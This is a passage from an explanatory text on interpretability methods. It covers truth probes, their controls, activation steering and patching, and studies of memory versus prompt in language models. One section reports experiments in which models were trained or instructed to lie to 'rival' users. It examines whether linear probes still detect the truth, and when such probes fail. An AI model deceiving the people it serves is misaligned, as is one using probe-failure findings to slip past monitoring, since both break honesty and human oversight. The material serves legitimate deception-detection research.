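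With rivals, the two labels are opposites. The AUROC for truth is the share of pairs in which a trial with bit 1 scores higher than a trial with bit 0. The AUROC for the prescribed answer counts the same pairs the other way round, because a trial with bit 1 now has the label 0. Since each tie adds half to both, the two must sum to one:

AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

For example, suppose two rival trials with bit 1 score 0.2 and 0.4, and two with bit 0 score 0.3 and 0.9. The bit-1 trial scores higher than the bit-0 trial in only one of the four pairs (0.4 against 0.3), so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer. A very low AUROC for truth is therefore the same result as a very high AUROC for the prescribed answer.

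#### The experiments

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards for telling the truth to allies and lying to rivals. He chose new letters to stand for 0 and 1 in each trial so that the answer wouldn't always be the same symbol. The table compares the AUROCs of probes fitted on ally trials alone and probes fitted on both ally and rival trials, when used to predict the true bit in new rival trials. All the probes use activations from the final layer.

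| Model | False answers to rivals, % | Fitted on allies | Fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards | 100 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with rewards | 100 | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to lie to rivals | 79.7 | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gave every rival the same bit | 46.5 | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, gave every rival the same bit | 53.5 | 0.969 | 1.000 |

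The first row averages three training runs. The activations still contained information about the true bit, even where the probe scored 0.006. Reversing that probe's scores would give 0.994, and the probe fitted on both kinds of user ranked every test trial correctly. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

The last two rows show that a probe fitted on allies doesn't have to follow the prescribed answer. In those models it mostly followed the truth, although the labels were just as ambiguous. We therefore can't predict from the fitting data which of the two a probe will follow.

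The probes fitted on both kinds of user had about twice as many examples, 700 compared with about 350, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The scores therefore show that a linear probe can recover the true bit, but not how much of the improvement comes from separating the two labels. Sample size alone seems unlikely to explain the rise in AUROC from 0.006 to 1.000, since a probe whose only problem was too little data should score nearer 0.5. Fitting on both kinds of user also requires known examples of deception, which someone monitoring a new model may not have.

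#### One frozen probe or many new ones

In another experiment, Jayabahu ran Llama-3.1-8B with 15 different instructions about how to treat rivals. He fitted a probe on allies under one instruction and tested this frozen probe under the other 14. He also fitted a new probe on allies under each instruction. The AUROCs of the new probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some instructions had reversed the model's representation of truth. The frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 throughout.

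Under one instruction, both the new and the frozen probe were 100% accurate on allies that neither had been fitted on, but on the same rivals the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. Perfect accuracy on ordinary test data therefore couldn't show which probe would work on rivals. The probes for outdated facts had a related weakness, because each language model had its own probe.

#### The bit is in the prompt

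The most important limit on these results is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the successful probes may have detected a copy of it rather than something the model had worked out or believed.

Jayabahu also tested prompts in which the model had to infer the bit. One prompt says that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q, so the bit is 0. A probe for Gemma-2-9B fitted on both kinds of user stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was already readable at layer 4. It is therefore unlikely that the probe was reading an inferred bit copied directly from the prompt. But none of the models lied reliably in this version, so the result doesn't show that the truth remains readable when a model consistently lies about something it has inferred.

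### Controls for a truth probe

The most useful control is to include conflict items in both the fitting and the test data. In the invented model, adding them to the fitting data changed the direction from (2, 6) to (2, 0). The researcher should report AUROC separately for the conflict items in the test data, since an average can hide failures on them, as it did with subject-verb agreement. For a probe of truth within a story, the conflict items should also include correct answers that appear early or only once.

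The researcher should then fit probes to the cues, such as a statement's likelihood or whether an object was mentioned last, and test how well these probes predict truth. Marks and Tegmark did this for likelihood, and the study of objects in boxes used probes for whether the text had mentioned an object. A simple formula based on sentence length and word frequency is also worth testing. If it predicts the labels as well as the truth probe does, there is little reason to think the probe has found truth.

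Shuffling the labels shows how well a probe can do by memorising. The researcher assigns "true" and "false" at random, fits a new probe and tests it on other examples. If the same cities appear in the training and test examples, each city should keep one random label throughout, so that the test reveals any benefit from memorising cities. Guo and colleagues used shuffled labels to check their probes for current values. But a probe that detects only familiarity would pass this test easily, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to familiarity as well as to truth.

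Another control removes the part of the activations that the cue predicts. For each activation, the researcher fits a straight line to the cue's value c and keeps only what is left over:

h′ = h − (a + bc)

Here a and b are the line's intercept and slope, estimated from the fitting data. The researcher then fits a new truth probe to the leftovers. In the invented model with all four kinds of statement, familiarity predicts only the second activation, so the probe can still read truth from the first. If the data include only statements whose truth and familiarity agree, familiarity predicts both activations exactly and leaves nothing for the probe to use, so its failure would not show that the model lacked a representation of truth. This control also removes only straight-line relationships with familiarity, so a probe could still use more complicated ones.

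In versions of the game where the answer was 0 or 1, Jayabahu removed the direction that separates the two answer tokens. The AUROCs hardly changed, staying at 0.000 in one model and falling from 0.998 to 0.997 in another. That direction alone therefore wasn't responsible for the results, but truth and the prescribed answer were still confounded in the fitting data.

A comparison between prompts, checkpoints or stages of training should include one frozen probe as well as newly fitted ones. If the results change only for the new probes, the difference may come from fitting. But a frozen probe can also give misleading results. When Jayabahu took probes fitted to a stated bit in Gemma-2-9B and applied them to an inferred bit, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while newly fitted probes reached 1.000.

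### Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but later layers may not use it. For example, a model could keep a copy of the secret bit that has no effect on its answer. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

Marks and Tegmark gave models two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a Spanish translation without a label. They added a probe's direction to the activations of a false translation, or subtracted it from those of a true one. They measured the effect by how far this moved the difference d between the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE":

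effect = (d after the change − d before) / (d for statements of the other kind − d before)

If d is −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, the gap is 1.6. Adding the direction might raise d for false statements to 0.4, an increase of 1.2, which gives an effect of 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model treats false statements exactly like true ones, or the reverse. The table gives the results for LLaMA-2-13B.

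| Probe fitted on | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities, with negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

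The two methods produced truth probes that classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but the probes' directions had very different effects. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses its direction. Marks and Tegmark explain that logistic regression tilts the probe's direction to avoid interference from other properties, which can improve classification but move the direction away from the one the model uses.

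The difference-of-means direction for likelihood was nearly as effective as the one for cities at making the model treat false statements as true. This may be because truth and likelihood almost always agree on affirmative Spanish statements, so the test had few items that could tell them apart. Repeating the test on negated translations would be more informative, because on those a change that makes a statement seem more familiar should make it seem less true.

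Jayabahu found an even larger gap between how accurately a direction recovered the truth and how much adding it affected the model's answers. In the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, one direction recovered the true bit perfectly, but adding it at strengths up to 1.35 times the typical activation size made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In the model instructed to lie, a less accurate direction affected the answers more. He added the same amount on every trial, though, so the additions could just have pushed the model towards saying 0 or 1.

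#### Swapping activations

Copying activations between two prompts doesn't require choosing a direction or a strength. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves its activations at one layer and token, and inserts them at the same place while the model processes the other prompt. If the answer changes to match the first prompt, those activations contained something the model uses. The prompts should differ in only one respect, so that only this difference can explain the change. Researchers used this method to locate the routers for beliefs and facts.

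Marks and Tegmark swapped activations between "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and "The city of Toronto is in Canada". In LLaMA-2-13B, swaps affected the model's output at three places: the name of the city, the end of the statement and the end of the prompt. The activations at the city's name probably represented only which city it was, and those at the end of the prompt contained the model's prediction. Marks and Tegmark thought the activations at the end of the statement might represent whether it was true, so they fitted their probes there.

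But changing Chicago to Toronto makes the statement more familiar as well as true, so the two sentences differ in more than one relevant way. A second pair could separate the two properties:

| Statement | True? | Familiar pairing? |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Chicago is in Canada. | no | no |
| The city of Toronto is in Canada. | yes | yes |
| The city of Chicago is not in Canada. | yes | no |
| The city of Toronto is not in Canada. | no | yes |

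Suppose the researcher copies activations from the end of the fourth statement into the third. If the activations represent whether a statement is true, the model should become more likely to answer "FALSE". If they represent how familiar a statement is, and the model treats familiar statements as true, it should become more likely to answer "TRUE". With a swap between the first two statements, we would expect "TRUE" in both cases.

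### Memory against the prompt

Researchers can also study what a model uses by making the prompt conflict with the training data. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) wrote prompts that gave a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then asked for Poland's capital. A model could answer "London" from the prompt or "Warsaw" from memory. They paired 248 countries and territories with one another's capitals, making 62,992 prompts. They tested GPT-2 and Pythia models, and counted how often names appeared in the Pile, the text used to train Pythia.

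The more often a country appeared in the training text, the more often the models gave its real capital, which fits the earlier evidence that exposure strengthens recall of a fact. Larger models also relied more on memory. Models were less likely to repeat a false capital with a common name, such as Beijing, than one with a rare name, such as Palikir. A preference for common answers would produce the opposite result. A model may be less likely to place Beijing in Poland because it strongly associates Beijing with China, although the experiment doesn't test this.

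#### Scaling attention heads

Yu and colleagues then looked for attention heads that favoured one answer over the other. A model adds up the outputs of its components to score each possible next token, so they could calculate how much each head contributed to the difference:

contribution = (head's output) · (vector for "London" − vector for "Warsaw")

A positive result favours the answer in the prompt, and a negative one favours memory. The study averaged each head's contribution over 200 prompts, chose one head of each kind, and multiplied its output by a number α while the model answered. Setting α to 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the head's output, and a negative number reverses it.

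In Pythia-1.4B, setting α to −0.7 for the memory head raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 26% to 86.2% and lowered the share from memory from 43% to 4%. The frequency of the country and of the false capital then made almost no difference, as expected if the head caused much of their effect.

However, a negative α reverses the head's output instead of just removing it. If the head normally adds 2 points to "Warsaw" relative to "London", setting α to −0.7 subtracts 1.4 points instead, a total change of 3.4. This shows that the head can control the answer, but it overstates how much the head normally contributes. Nearly all answers also came from the prompt, which left few that frequency could affect.

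The other changes had smaller effects. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of answers that came from memory from 43% to only 50%. Strengthening the head that favoured the prompt raised the share of answers that came from the prompt by about 12 points, but the effects of frequency remained.

The memory head mainly promoted words related to geography, and the same scaling failed on a set of questions about other subjects, where the models gave fewer answers of both kinds and more invalid ones. The head therefore doesn't seem to represent truth in general. The experiment also didn't swap activations. To test whether a country's frequency acts through this head, a researcher could copy only the head's attention pattern from a prompt about a common country into a matched prompt about a rare one, leaving the names unchanged. If the model then answered from memory more often, the head's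 attention pattern would explain part of the effect of frequency.

#### A replication on 31 models

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the tests of frequency and size on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral families. It used 47,299 prompts about capitals and added questions about sports, authors, company founders, headquarters and official languages. Larger models again tended to rely more on memory, with a rank correlation of 0.48 between model size and how often they answered with the remembered capital.

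Some of this happens because larger models can recall more facts. The smaller models almost never gave the real author of a book when the prompt named a false one, but many of them couldn't name the author even when the prompt made no false claim. Their failures are therefore weak evidence that they follow the prompt over memory. Most models with more than about a billion parameters could recall the capitals and official languages, so those questions better test whether a model follows the prompt or its memory.

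The effect of a country's frequency was clear in 17 of the 31 models but absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may know even rare countries so well that frequency no longer matters. They also note that their frequency estimates come from a general collection of text and may be wrong for Qwen3.

Small changes to the prompt often mattered more than frequency. Rewording the question changed the rate of answers from memory by up to 95 percentage points. In Qwen3-14B, for example, a plain question and a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of…" gave very different results. Further training after pretraining raised the rate at which models answered with the remembered capital by an average of 41 points in one version of Ministral, but lowered it by 14 in another and by 10 in Qwen3.

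When 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells were added between the false claim and the question, the share of Pythia-2.8B's answers taken from the prompt rose from 29% to 93%. A preference for recent text would have lowered this share, because the added text put the false claim further from the question. In several Qwen3 and Ministral models, the same text made answers from the prompt less common.

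These results make it hard to say that any model generally favours its memory or the prompt. The replication did not repeat the head-scaling experiment. Instead, it measured how strongly each layer favoured each of the two answers, and these measurements separated clearly only in the second half of the network. This shows where the preference becomes readable, but finding the components that cause it in the newer models would require changing their activations.
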